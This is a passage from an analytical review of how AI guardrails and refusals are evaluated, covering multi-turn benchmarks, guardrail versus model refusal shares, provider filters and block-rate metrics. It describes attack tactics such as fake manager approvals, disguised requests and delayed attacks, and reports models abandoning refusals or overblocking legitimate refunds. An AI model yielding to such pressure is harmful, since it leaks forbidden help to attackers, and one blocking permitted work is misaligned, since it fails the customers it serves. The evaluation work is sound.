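Both gates in *HRGuard* end the dialogue, so their refusals last by design. Most agents stay available after refusing, so the user can try again, and a first refusal may only delay the harmful answer.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models acting as agents in simulated workplaces. Another model plays the attacker and adapts to the agent's responses. It typically asks the agent to summarise a confidential report and later to send it outside the company. If the agent refuses, the attacker may claim that a manager has already approved the request. The conversations averaged 14.7 turns. The benchmark counts a failure only if the agent performs or enables a forbidden action, whatever the agent writes.

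The post-refusal failure rate is

PFR = (trajectories that refuse at first and later fail) / (trajectories that refuse at first).

It ranged from 5% to 60%. The table gives five of the models. Every column except PFR is a share of all adversarial trajectories.

| Model | Refuses at first | Refuses, then fails | PFR | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
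| GPT-4o | 57% | 15% | 27% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 17% | 34% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 12% | 60% | 58% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6 are inconsistent. A trajectory that refuses and then fails also counts as a failure, so the third column can't exceed the last, but for these models it does. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed in only 2% of trajectories, its PFR could be at most 2/81, or about 2.5%. The broad contrast between strong and weak models probably holds, but small differences among the strongest models mean little.

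PFR should also be reported with its denominator. Mistral Large 3 has a much higher PFR than Gemma 3 27B, but it refuses and then fails in fewer trajectories (12% compared with 17%) because it seldom refuses. Most of its failures happen without any initial refusal.

Attackers seem to overcome refusals partly by adapting to them and partly by having more attempts. When Asif and colleagues stopped the attacker from seeing the agent's previous response, GPT-4o's failure rate fell from 22% to 11%. When they varied the number of turns allowed, GPT-4o failed in 5% of trajectories limited to one turn, 11% of those limited to four, 17% of those limited to eight and 22% at full length. Among trajectories that have not yet failed, the implied risk of failure falls from 5% on the first turn to about 2% a turn over the next three and about 1% a turn after the eighth.

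### Safe first answers about medicines

A test with fixed follow-ups removes the effect of an adaptive attacker. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn scenarios with the help of language models, and two physicians reviewed them all. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, asks for medication advice and declares an intention to self-treat. The next two messages seek the same advice in different ways, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe or what another patient might take. Eight models received the same user messages, giving 4,000 conversations.

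A judge model labelled each response safe, leaky or unsafe. Unsafe responses gave guidance the user could act on, such as a drug or a dose, even if they also advised seeing a doctor. Leaky responses disclosed relevant information without going that far. Safe responses included refusals, but also explanations of the risk and referrals to a doctor. The collapse rate is therefore slightly broader than a rate of abandoned refusals:

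collapse rate = (conversations safe on turn 1 and unsafe on turn 2 or 3) / (conversations safe on turn 1).

Of the 4,000 conversations, 2,915 began with a safe response, and 1,789 of these later became unsafe, a collapse rate of 61.4%. Every conversation ran for all three turns, so the hazard needs no adjustment for early endings:

| Turn | Safe at first and not yet unsafe | First unsafe response | Hazard |
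|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,915 | 1,565 | 53.7% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 224 | 16.6% |

Grok 4.3 had the lowest collapse rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%. Most conversations with the models that collapse more often dropped out of the count on turn 2, so a larger share of the remaining conversations were with models that collapse less often. The fall from 53.7% to 16.6% therefore doesn't show that a refusal grows stronger once it has survived a turn.

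The wording of the follow-up also mattered. When the second message asked what other people take, 79.9% of the conversations that had started safely became unsafe at once. When it asked about getting medicine from a pharmacy, 21.5% did. Jamil and Schmitt didn't assign question types independently of the medical scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of this gap.

First-turn results did not reliably predict later behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe guidance on the first turn less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% compared with 33.8%), but its collapse rate was much higher (96.2% compared with 70.9%). The collapse rate can also be misleading, because it excludes conversations that were unsafe from the start. Llama 4 Maverick had a slightly lower collapse rate than DeepSeek v4 Pro (79.5% compared with 81.9%), but more of its conversations contained unsafe guidance at some point (90.6% compared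 with 86.6%). Llama 4 Maverick gave unsafe guidance on the first turn in 55% of its conversations.

Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe on turn 2, 495 were safe again on turn 3, so a label based only on the last turn would miss the unsafe guidance in those 495.

The collapse rate depends moderately on how responses are labelled. Counting leaky responses as unsafe raises it from 61.4% to 70.7%. Two physicians labelled a random sample of 400 conversations and agreed on a final label for each response. Their labels gave a collapse rate of 60.1% in the sample, compared with 54.7% from the judge's labels, so the judge probably understated the rate.

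In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, by contrast, conversations that began with a refusal seldom produced a harmful answer later. The difference may be due to the requests. A model would answer questions about what doctors prescribe in most other conversations, and they become unsafe only because of what the user declared on turn 1. A guardrail that checks each message by itself would also have difficulty recognizing them as unsafe.

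## Separating the guardrail's refusals from the model's

When a protected agent refuses a request, the refusal may come from the guardrail, the model, or a filter run by the model's provider. A refusal rate based on the delivered answers counts all three. An operator who attributes every refusal to the guardrail could be paying for a component that does almost nothing.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, calculate how much of the total the guardrail produced:

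guardrail's share = B / (B + M),

where B is the number of guardrail blocks and M is the number of refusals by the model. If the guardrail blocks 30 requests and the model refuses 45 of those that get through, the share is 30/75, or 40%.

In these tests, the guardrail checks each request before the model answers, so a blocked request never reaches the model and can't also count as a model refusal. Evaluators identify the blocks by exact matching, then use a model judge to identify refusals among the other responses. They can also calculate the share for old experiments without rerunning them, as long as they kept the responses.

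Other guardrail designs need more care. An output check acts on an answer that may already be a refusal, so the analyst should count only what the user received. An agent that retries after a block can produce both a blocked draft and a refusal in the same turn. A guardrail that only rewrites messages never blocks, so its share would be zero even if it rewrote many of them.

### One guardrail, three shares

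Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard as a text guardrail in front of two openly available models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, which accept both text and images. They ran the models themselves, so there was no hidden provider filter. They tested each combination of settings with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench.

The text that the guardrail received varied between tests. In some, the request was in an image and the text was a harmless placeholder. In others, the guardrail received a disguised version of the request, exactly as the attacker would send it. In the rest, the guardrail received the original request, while the model still received the disguised version.

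| What the guardrail received | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| Disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| Original request | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The model produced most of the refusals when requests were disguised. When the guardrail received the original requests, it blocked nearly all of them, leaving the model almost nothing to refuse. A second round of tests gave nearly the same result, with the guardrail producing 40% to 46% of the refusals for disguised requests and 99% for the originals.

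The 99% could not occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. Zhang and colleagues trace the error to test software that stores each request in a single field, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark contains. They found places in other published code where the same mistake would be easy to make, but they didn't find any published results that it had inflated.

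Another difference is that the requests in the placeholder tests' images were not disguised, so the model refusals in that row can't be compared with those below it. The zero is unaffected, because the guardrail received the same placeholder whatever the image contained. When the same undisguised requests arrived as text, WildGuard blocked all 100, and its share was 100%. The share depends on the guardrail, the model and the requests, so an operator shouldn't expect it to be the same on other traffic.

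### A guardrail that never receives the content

A guardrail that blocks none of 100 harmful requests seems very inaccurate. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with benign requests, some ordinary and some chosen because guardrails tend to block them by mistake. They also tested Llama Guard 3, another text guardrail, and GuardReasoner-VL, which can check images. The table shows how many requests each guardrail blocked out of 100.

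| Guardrail | Request arrives as | Harmful | Benign, easily mistaken | Benign, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 made the same decision on all 300 requests with images, so the content can't have influenced it. Both guardrails accept only text, and the test software removed the image before calling them. The decisions alone would also fit a guardrail that received every image and always let it pass. With a commercial guardrail that only the vendor can inspect, the benign test would therefore show that the content made no difference, but not why.

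Separating the guardrail's refusals from the model's helps identify what to fix. A stricter threshold can't help if the guardrail never receives the request, but using a guardrail that checks images can. The total refusal rate would hardly have revealed this problem on InternVL3, because the model refused most of the image requests by itself. The system refused 100 image requests with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with WildGuard, but GuardReasoner-VL had blocked 99 and WildGuard none.

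### The effect of installing the guardrail

Even a correct share doesn't measure what the guardrail changed, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. Let b be the proportion of blocked requests that the model would have refused. With the guardrail, the system refuses B + M requests. Without it, the model refuses the same M requests plus bB of those that the guardrail would have blocked. The difference is

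effect on refusals = (B + M) − (M + bB) = (1 − b)B.

The formula for the share doesn't contain b, so b can't be calculated from counts of blocks and refusals in the protected system. Measuring the effect requires a matched run, in which the same model answers the same requests under the same settings with the guardrail off. The analyst then compares the two outcomes for each request.

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 forbidden requests on its own, and an operator tries two guardrails on the same 100 requests. Guardrail A mostly blocks requests the model would have refused anyway, while most of those blocked by Guardrail B are ones the model would have answered.

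| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of requests the model would refuse | 55 | 5 |
| Blocks of requests the model would answer | 2 | 25 |
| Refusals by the model | 5 | 55 |
| All refusals | 62 | 85 |
| Guardrail's share | 57/62 = 92% | 30/85 = 35% |
| Effect on refusals | 62 − 60 = 2 | 85 − 60 = 25 |

Choosing by share would favour A, although B stops over twelve times as many requests that the model would have answered.

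Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 undisguised text requests, whether it was placed in front of InternVL3 or Pixtral. Those blocks made up 84% of the system's refusals with InternVL3 and 89% with Pixtral. But InternVL3 refused 96 requests without the guardrail, and the system still refused 96 with it, while harmful answers stayed at 5%. Pixtral refused only 14 by itself. Adding the guardrail raised the total to 91 and cut harmful answers from 45% to 9%.

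Refusals on Pixtral rose by 77 percentage points, but harmful answers fell by only 36 points. Many of the blocks must have replaced responses that the judge rated as neither refusals nor harmful, such as evasive or useless ones. An evaluator should decide in advance whether to report the rise in refusals or the fall in harmful answers as the main result.

In the tests with disguised requests, the share was also a poor predictor of the guardrail's effect. InternVL3 had the highest share (45%) but the smallest reduction in harmful answers, 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Pixtral had a share of 41% and a reduction of 20 points. When the guardrail received the original requests, the apparent reductions were 38 to 59 points, roughly 2.5 to 6 times as large as in the realistic tests.

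The two runs should take place close together. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 tests on different days under the same settings, and the rate of harmful answers varied by up to 10 percentage points, with a median of 2. A difference of a few points between runs weeks apart could therefore be drift rather than an effect of the guardrail. On test requests, a single run with the guardrail in observe-only mode avoids this problem, because it records both the guardrail's decision and the model's answer to every request.

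### Filters run by the provider

If the provider has its own filter, its blocks (P) also count toward the total, and the guardrail's share is B / (B + M + P). An analyst who counts the provider's blocks as model refusals still gets the guardrail's share right but overstates the model's. This could become a problem when the operator moves the same model to another provider. Counting the provider's blocks as the guardrail's inflates the guardrail's share.

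A filter can account for nearly all the refusals in a test. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic's filter returned empty responses to 82–93% of one type of disguised request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whichever defence was in place. The tests counted empty responses as refusals, so the near-zero rate of harmful answers was little evidence of how well the model or the defences worked.

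*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level from model-level refusals by the form of the response. A system-level refusal is an error message or an absence of output, and a model-level refusal is an answer in which the model declines. On tasks with text output, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level and most of Gemini 2.5's were system-level. GPT-5 also refused more often overall. The two models would therefore have refused at quite different rates for a user who got past the provider's filter.

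On tasks with image output, all refusals by both systems were system-level. Lee and colleagues suggest that extra filters on image generation may be the reason. A service that returns only images may also be unable to refuse in words. Gemini's text and image tasks used different models, so comparing its results across those tasks is partly a comparison of models. The two categories would also not be enough for an agent with its own guardrail, because an error message could come from the operator's guardrail or the provider's filter.

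*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reports how often provider filters intervened when models controlled a robot. The instructions are harmless, but the scene contains a hazard, such as two chemicals that must not be mixed. In some settings the model answers a question or writes a plan, and in others it controls the robot step by step. Each task also has a version without the hazard, and most have one with a safe alternative. When the provider's filter blocks an answer, Alt counts it as a refusal.

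In the question and plan settings, the filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 of 1,280 runs (2.5%), but 27 of those were in a single task, where it blocked 22.5% of runs. With step-by-step control, the filter ended at least one turn in 42 of 340 laboratory runs (12%). All 42 were in two tasks with a combined 120 runs, 35% of which were affected. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the filter blocked only five first answers each, all in the same version of one task in one setting, which each model attempted ten times. The provider therefore determined half of those first answers, which an average over the whole benchmark would hide.

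The blocks could also have made a model look safer than it was. In the question and plan settings, Claude Fable 5.2 chose the hazardous action in 96 of the 440 runs with a hazard, or 22%. If all 32 blocked answers came from those 440 runs and would have been unsafe, the rate without the filter would have been 29%. The model may instead have declined in all 32. Finding out would require running it without the provider's filter, which outside researchers can rarely arrange.

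Testers without access to the guardrail's log can try to infer the source of each refusal. Hackett and Garraghan (2026) distinguished guardrail blocks from model refusals using status codes, response times and wording. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, but they first had to probe each system to learn its response patterns. An operator with access to the log doesn't need to infer the source.

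### When a block changes the rest of the conversation

Zhang and colleagues used single prompts, so a block on one request could not affect another. The formula (1 − b)B no longer gives the whole effect in a conversation, where a block can affect later requests.

Suppose a user asks the shop's agent for a threatening letter. Without a guardrail, the model refuses three times before the user gives up. With a guardrail that blocks the request and closes the chat, the conversation has one block and no model refusals. The guardrail accounts for 100% of the refusals in that conversation, although installing it reduced the number from three to one and the user gets no letter in either case.

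The guardrail's share of refusals can also be too low. Suppose the chat stays open after the block, and the fixed refusal in its history leads the model to refuse the next three requests, which it would otherwise have answered. The guardrail's share is 25%, but the guardrail caused all four refusals.

Later turns can undo a block as well. In *SayDo*, a simulated operator insists up to three times after the model declines, without adding new information about the hazard. Models that had declined then carried out the hazardous action in 10% of chat runs and 22% of runs with step-by-step control. *SayDo* doesn't separate runs that began with a filter block from those that began with the model's own refusal, so it is unclear whether blocks or refusals last better.

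A matched run for conversations has to start from the same user goals and let the conversation develop once with the guardrail and once without it. The simulated user must react to what the agent actually sends, because a fixed script would continue as if the block had never happened. The run should measure the outcome of the whole conversation, such as whether the user had obtained the forbidden content by the end. Comparing individual turns is safe only up to the first block, because the two conversations diverge after that.

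## What activity shows about harm prevented

A guardrail's activity adds correct and mistaken blocks together, as in the formula for adjusting a block rate to the traffic mix:

activity = (harmful share × recall) + (benign share × false positive rate).

Multiplying the harmful share by recall gives the correct blocks as a share of all turns, and multiplying the benign share by the false positive rate gives the false ones. Working backwards from activity to recall is impossible, because many combinations on the right-hand side give the same total. For example, suppose 10,000 turns include 500 harmful ones:

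| | Accurate guardrail | Inaccurate guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful turns blocked | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Benign turns blocked | 50 of 9,500 | 450 of 9,500 |
| Activity | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Harmful turns let through | 50 | 450 |

Even if 5% of the turns were known to be harmful, a guardrail that blocked 5% of turns could have any recall from zero to 100%, because the turns it blocked might not be the harmful ones. High activity therefore can't establish strong protection, but low activity can rule it out if harmful requests are known to be common, because a guardrail can't block more harmful turns than it blocks in total. If it blocked only 100 of the 10,000 turns and 500 were harmful, its recall could be at most 20%.

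Activity also depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. In this example, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to activity, while raising recall by one point adds 0.05. The ratio is 19 to 1, and it would be 99 to 1 if only 1% of turns were harmful.

### What a rise, a fall or a zero can mean

The next table starts from the accurate guardrail and changes one thing at a time, except in the row with nothing to block. Each case has 10,000 turns, and the model would answer every harmful request that got through.

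| What happened | Harmful turns | Harmful turns blocked | Benign turns blocked | Activity | Harmful turns let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 450 | 50 | 5.0% | 50 |
| Harmful requests doubled | 1,000 | 900 | 47 | 9.5% | 100 |
| A stricter threshold added only false blocks | 500 | 450 | 500 | 9.5% | 50 |
| Recall became perfect | 500 | 500 | 50 | 5.5% | 0 |
| Harmful requests became rarer | 100 | 90 | 52 | 1.4% | 10 |
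| Attackers found wording that the guardrail misses | 500 | 90 | 50 | 1.4% | 410 |
| Nobody asked for anything harmful, and there were no false blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Somebody switched the guardrail off | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 500 |

The rise to 9.5% could mean that twice as much harmful content is getting through or that the guardrail is obstructing ten times as many legitimate users. The fall to 1.4% could be very good or very bad. Perfect recall, the best possible improvement to the guardrail, changes activity by only half a percentage point.

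Activity may also rise because agents retry blocked actions, users rephrase blocked requests, or the log starts to include a new type of event. *Persona Guardrail* describes a system used by Uber that rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) before it reaches the guardrail model. In a sample of live traffic, 2.1% of prompts were too long. If the log started counting these rejections as blocks, activity would rise by about two percentage points, even though the content of those prompts had not been checked.

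Activity may fall because blocked users have left, because users have learned what the guardrail won't allow, or because a new model refuses more requests itself, leaving less for an output check to block. A count of zero may also mean that the guardrail never received the content, or that it crashed and the log recorded a pass.

### When more blocks bring little more recall

*Persona Guardrail* gives enough detail to calculate activity, recall and the false positive rate for five versions of a guardrail. The test set has 2,000 messages to or from four imaginary agents, which handle office documents, Slack messages, banking and travel. A user's message and an agent's response count as separate turns. The guardrail should allow 1,004 of the messages and block 996.

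The simplest version gives a language model a general description of the agent and asks it to judge each message. The other versions add an allowlist (permitted requests and responses), a revised allowlist, a blocklist (prohibited requests and responses), or both lists. The table's last column applies each version's recall and false positive rate to traffic in which the guardrail should block only 1% of turns.

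| Version | Correct blocks | False blocks | Activity | Recall | False positive rate | Activity if 1% should be blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 747 | 37 | 39.2% | 75.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Allowlist | 897 | 37 | 46.7% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Revised allowlist | 949 | 36 | 49.3% | 95.3% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Blocklist alone | 508 | 87 | 29.8% | 51.0% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 976 | 82 | 52.9% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 9.1% |

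Moving from the general description to the allowlist added a net 150 blocks, all correct. Adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist produced another 73 blocks, but only 27 were correct. The blocklist raised activity by 3.7 percentage points and recall by 2.7, and it more than doubled the false positive rate.

On the test set, the versions with more activity also have higher recall because half of the messages should be blocked, which is unlikely in ordinary use. If only 1% should be blocked, the first three versions are almost equally active, although their recall ranges from 75% to 95%. The two versions with a blocklist both have an activity of 9.1%, but one catches 98% of what it should and the other 51%, so an operator couldn't tell them apart by block rate alone.

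Even a correct block may have little to do with harm. About half of the messages that should be blocked are attacks, and the rest are out of scope, such as an ordinary banking request sent to the travel agent. Judging by the detection rates for each group, the revised allowlist made 202 more correct blocks than the general description did, but only 22 of them stopped attacks. The other 180 stopped out-of-scope requests, which may be useful because an agent is more likely to make things up outside its field. Reporting all 202 as prevented attacks would overstate the harm prevented.

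### The cost to legitimate customers

A test that contains only attacks can't measure how often a guardrail blocks legitimate requests. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs every attack with at least one legitimate request of a similar kind. In one attack, a simulated customer returns a speaker and asks a shop's agent to send the refund as a new gift card to an unfamiliar email address. In the matching legitimate task, the same customer asks for the refund on a gift card already on the account.

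The attacker tries one tactic after another, such as claiming that a supervisor approved the request weeks ago. If none works, the attacker gives up and asks for the permitted refund. The agent fails if it calls a forbidden tool or leaves the shop's database in the wrong state. An agent that resists the fraud but refuses the permitted refund also fails.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested six models with adapted versions of the two guardrails that Kang and colleagues had compared. ToolGuard applies fixed rules, and PolicyGuard also reads the conversation. Both check only actions that change something. The first two rows of the table give the range across the six models, and the other rows give averages.

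| | No guardrail | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked during attacks | none | 5.0–25.0% | 20.7–57.5% |
| Actions blocked during legitimate tasks | none | 0.0–5.9% | 18.4–38.3% |
| Attacks in which the agent failed | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 91% | 95% | 85% |

PolicyGuard intervened far more often than ToolGuard but lowered the failure rate by only one percentage point more. Agents using it also completed about ten fewer legitimate tasks per hundred. The legitimate actions it blocked most often included returns, password-reset links and account recovery requests, all of which resemble actions that attackers wanted.

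PolicyGuard blocked at least one action in 15.5% to 40.6% of legitimate tasks, depending on the model. Hashemi Rad and colleagues warn that not all of these blocks were mistakes. Agents sometimes respond to a customer's legitimate request with a wrong action, such as issuing store credit that nobody has approved. Without a guardrail, agents called a forbidden tool in 2.8% of legitimate tasks. ToolGuard reduced this to zero, which may partly explain why agents completed more of those tasks with it than without it.

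A block can also only delay an action, as when a guardrail holds a return until the customer confirms it. A guardrail does the clearest harm when it never lets a permitted action through. PolicyGuard did this in 8.1% of legitimate tasks, at most about half of the tasks in which it blocked anything. In a log that records only whether a block occurred, a prevented mistake, a short delay and a permanent obstruction look the same.

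To combine safety with usefulness, Hashemi Rad and colleagues propose paired selective trustworthiness (PST):

PST = (1/n) Σ r<sub>s</sub>c<sub>s</sub>,

where n is the number of attacks, r<sub>s</sub> is 1 if the agent handles attack s safely and explicitly refuses the forbidden part, and c<sub>s</sub> is the share of the matching legitimate tasks that it completes. An agent that refuses an attack but completes only half of the matching tasks gets half a point, and one that refuses everybody gets nothing.

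The average refusal rate in attacks was 58.7% without a guardrail, 66.8% with ToolGuard and 67.4% with PolicyGuard, so PolicyGuard seems slightly better. But ToolGuard did better on PST, which was 54.7% without a guardrail, 63.3% with ToolGuard and 56.8% with PolicyGuard.

### Blocked actions and unsafe successes

In a longer task, stopping one action does not ensure a safe result. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. It ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times for every combination of two fairly small models and three designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

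In the basic design, the agent acts directly. The second design, Triad, adds a planning step and a verifier that can reject an action before it takes effect. Triad-Safety also gives the verifier the company's rules. The agent can revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in one turn, the system carries out the last proposal anyway.

A task succeeds if the database ends in the right state. The success is safe if the agent also broke no rules along the way, such as those against changing a booking before checking the customer's identity or making up a customer's details. The recovery rate is the chance that an episode with at least one intervention succeeds, safely or not. The table gives the results for Triad-Safety, with the basic design's safe successes for comparison.

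| Model and domain | All successes | Recovery rate | Safe successes | Safe successes, basic design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 23.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 25.3% | 23.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 5.5% | 6.1% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Sah and colleagues take the low recovery rates as evidence that agents can't find a permitted alternative after a rejection. But the rates are close to the success rates for all episodes, so the agents may simply have been bad at the tasks. With either verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes that had no rejections or technical errors, and in 18.7% of those that had only rejections. A recovery rate is hard to interpret without a comparison of this kind, and even this one may be unfair because rejections probably happened more often on certain tasks. (A separate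 recovery rate for safety rejections was zero in retail, but for GPT-OSS-20B it rested on only three cases.)

Intervention frequency in this study is the trigger rate for verifier rejections. The paper reports counts of 41 to 246 per setting but doesn't state their unit. If they are counts of episodes, the trigger rate was between 27% and 71%. This is plausible because the counts add up to only 1,030, while the paper reports 2,414 separate runs of rejections.

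Elsewhere, Sah and colleagues define an intervention more broadly, to include technical errors such as an invalid tool call. An analyst who used this definition would count a formatting mistake as a safety intervention.

The verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in retail. The paper also describes the 94% as a share of episodes, which would be a different measure. Yet unsafe successes hardly changed, making up 21.2% of retail episodes in the basic design and 20.9% with Triad-Safety.

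The rule that accepts an action after three rejections can explain little of this, because only 28 episodes reached the limit. A better explanation may be that the verifier's instructions told it to approve every search for a customer's identity. GPT-OSS-20B's most common violation in retail was making up details, such as looking up a customer under the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345. The verifier could therefore reject many other actions and still let this violation through.

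The interception rate also counts proposals rather than outcomes. If an agent proposes the same forbidden refund three times, the verifier can intercept it each time, and the system will then pay it anyway. The log would contain three apparent successes even though the customer received the money.

### Consulting a warning and acting on it

Some guardrails advise the agent instead of blocking its actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a world model, here a language model that predicts an action's consequences. The agent may ignore the prediction in one setting, while in another the prediction can block the action and make the agent propose a new one.

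Zhao and colleagues report how often agents in the advisory setting invoked a forecast, how often doing so changed the action, and how often safety improved. These are the results on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style computer tasks. The last column gives the change in safety score, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with the same model without forecasts.

| Model | Invocation | Action change | Safety improvement | Change in safety score |
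|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.5% | 95.3% | 12.5% | −3.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.9% | 89.9% | 20.0% | +0.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.8% | 90.3% | 16.7% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 88.1% | 0.0% | +2.6 |

The three percentages have different denominators, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. The first two alone would mislead an operator into thinking that the forecasts were making agents much more careful. Qwen3.5-27B consulted forecasts and changed its actions most often, but its safety score fell the furthest. GPT-5.6 Terra had the largest gain, although it consulted forecasts least and none of its changes counted as an improvement. Its gain may have come from something other than the forecasts, including chance.

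When the forecasts could block actions, all four models' safety scores rose by 2.7 to 10 points. Three of the four completed less of their work, and the average task used 6.3 times as many tokens as without forecasts. Results were less consistent on simulated household tasks, where the share completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

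Zhao and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the forecasts and found that safety gains could persist. Perhaps interrupting an agent makes it reconsider, whatever the reason given. If so, a block can prevent harm even when the guardrail misidentifies the danger, and the accuracy of its warnings would be a poor measure of how well it prevents harm.

### The case for using activity

Activity is still useful evidence. Most guardrails log it automatically, so it takes almost no extra work to collect. It also covers all the traffic and is available within minutes. Labelling a sample takes days of human work, and a matched run without the guardrail may be too dangerous to try on real users.

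Activity is also sensitive to large failures. If the accurate guardrail stopped working, activity would fall from 5% to zero, and the operator would probably notice the same day. Hundreds of false blocks from a new threshold would be obvious too. A modest loss of recall is much harder to detect. A fall from 90% to 80% would reduce activity from 5% to 4.5%, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.6 points between two weeks of 10,000 turns each, even if all turns were independent.

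Activity can also be the first step in an estimate of prevention. Multiplying the number of blocks by precision gives the number of correct blocks, and reviewers can estimate precision from a sample of the blocked turns alone. If they find that 90 of 100 sampled blocks were correct, the 500 blocks in the example contain about 450 correct ones. (Recall is more difficult, because it requires a search for misses among the turns that the guardrail let through.)

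A correct block does not necessarily prevent harm. Suppose a guardrail blocks 500 requests, 450 of them correctly, and the model would have refused 300 of those 450 anyway. Of the other 150, suppose 20 came from people who would have used the answer to hurt somebody, and five of those people found the same information elsewhere. The guardrail then prevented 15 harmful acts. The log records only the 500 blocks. Reviewers can estimate how many were correct, and a test without the guardrail can estimate how many requests the model would have refused, but the 20 and the five depend on what users intended and what they did after leaving.

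If the ratio of blocks to harmful acts stayed the same, activity would track prevention well even if nobody knew the ratio. A 20% rise in blocks would mean 20% more harm prevented. This may be roughly true over a few weeks with the same users, model and guardrail. But operators usually want to know how much harm was prevented after one of these has changed, and then it is no longer true.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

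A block stops one answer, but the user may get the same content later. Suppose 100 attackers each try up to five wordings of a request and stop as soon as one works. The guardrail has a 90% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that all five of an attacker's attempts fail is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so about 41 attackers succeed even though the guardrail blocks about 369 attempts.

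If the attackers had given up after one attempt, there would have been 90 blocks and ten successes. Persistence therefore quadruples both activity and the number of people who get the harmful answer. Recall is 90% in both cases because it is calculated over turns, not people. Real attempts are not independent, and a guardrail that recognises a reworded request would do better. Even so, the share of users who eventually succeed is a better measure of prevention than the number of blocks.

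After a long stretch with nothing to block, a conversation can also be riskier than a new one. In a second part of *TACT-Bench*, the attacker first makes a legitimate, unrelated request and attacks only after the agent has handled it. Agents without a guardrail failed in 56.3% of these attacks, compared with 39.3% when the attack came at the start. Giving each type of attack the same weight left the gap almost unchanged. Repeating the shop's policy just before the attack didn't lower the failure rate in the two models that Hashemi Rad and colleagues checked.

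Guardrail activity can also fall because users leave. An attacker may move to a chatbot with no guardrail, or a legitimate customer may leave after a false block. In both cases activity falls, as it would if the threat had passed. To tell these cases apart, an operator would at least need to record what blocked users did next, such as rephrasing, changing the subject, asking for a person or closing the chat.

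### Harm caused by blocks

A false block can harm the user. In *TACT-Bench*, it could leave a customer without a refund or locked out of an account. The harm could be worse in a conversation about health or distress. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have been thinking about suicide, and the chatbot writes a sympathetic reply with a crisis line number. If a self-harm filter replaces this reply with "I can't discuss that topic", the person loses both the conversation and the number. The log records an intervention in a high-risk category, which may look like a success.

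Let v be the average harm that a correct block prevents and c the average harm that a false block causes. The net benefit of TP correct blocks and FP false ones is

TP × v − FP × c.

Both guardrails have an activity of 5%, but the accurate one makes 450 correct blocks and 50 false ones, while the inaccurate one makes 50 correct blocks and 450 false ones. The accurate guardrail does more good than harm unless a false block does more than nine times as much harm as a correct block does good. The inaccurate guardrail does more good than harm only if a correct block does more than nine times as much good as a false block does harm.

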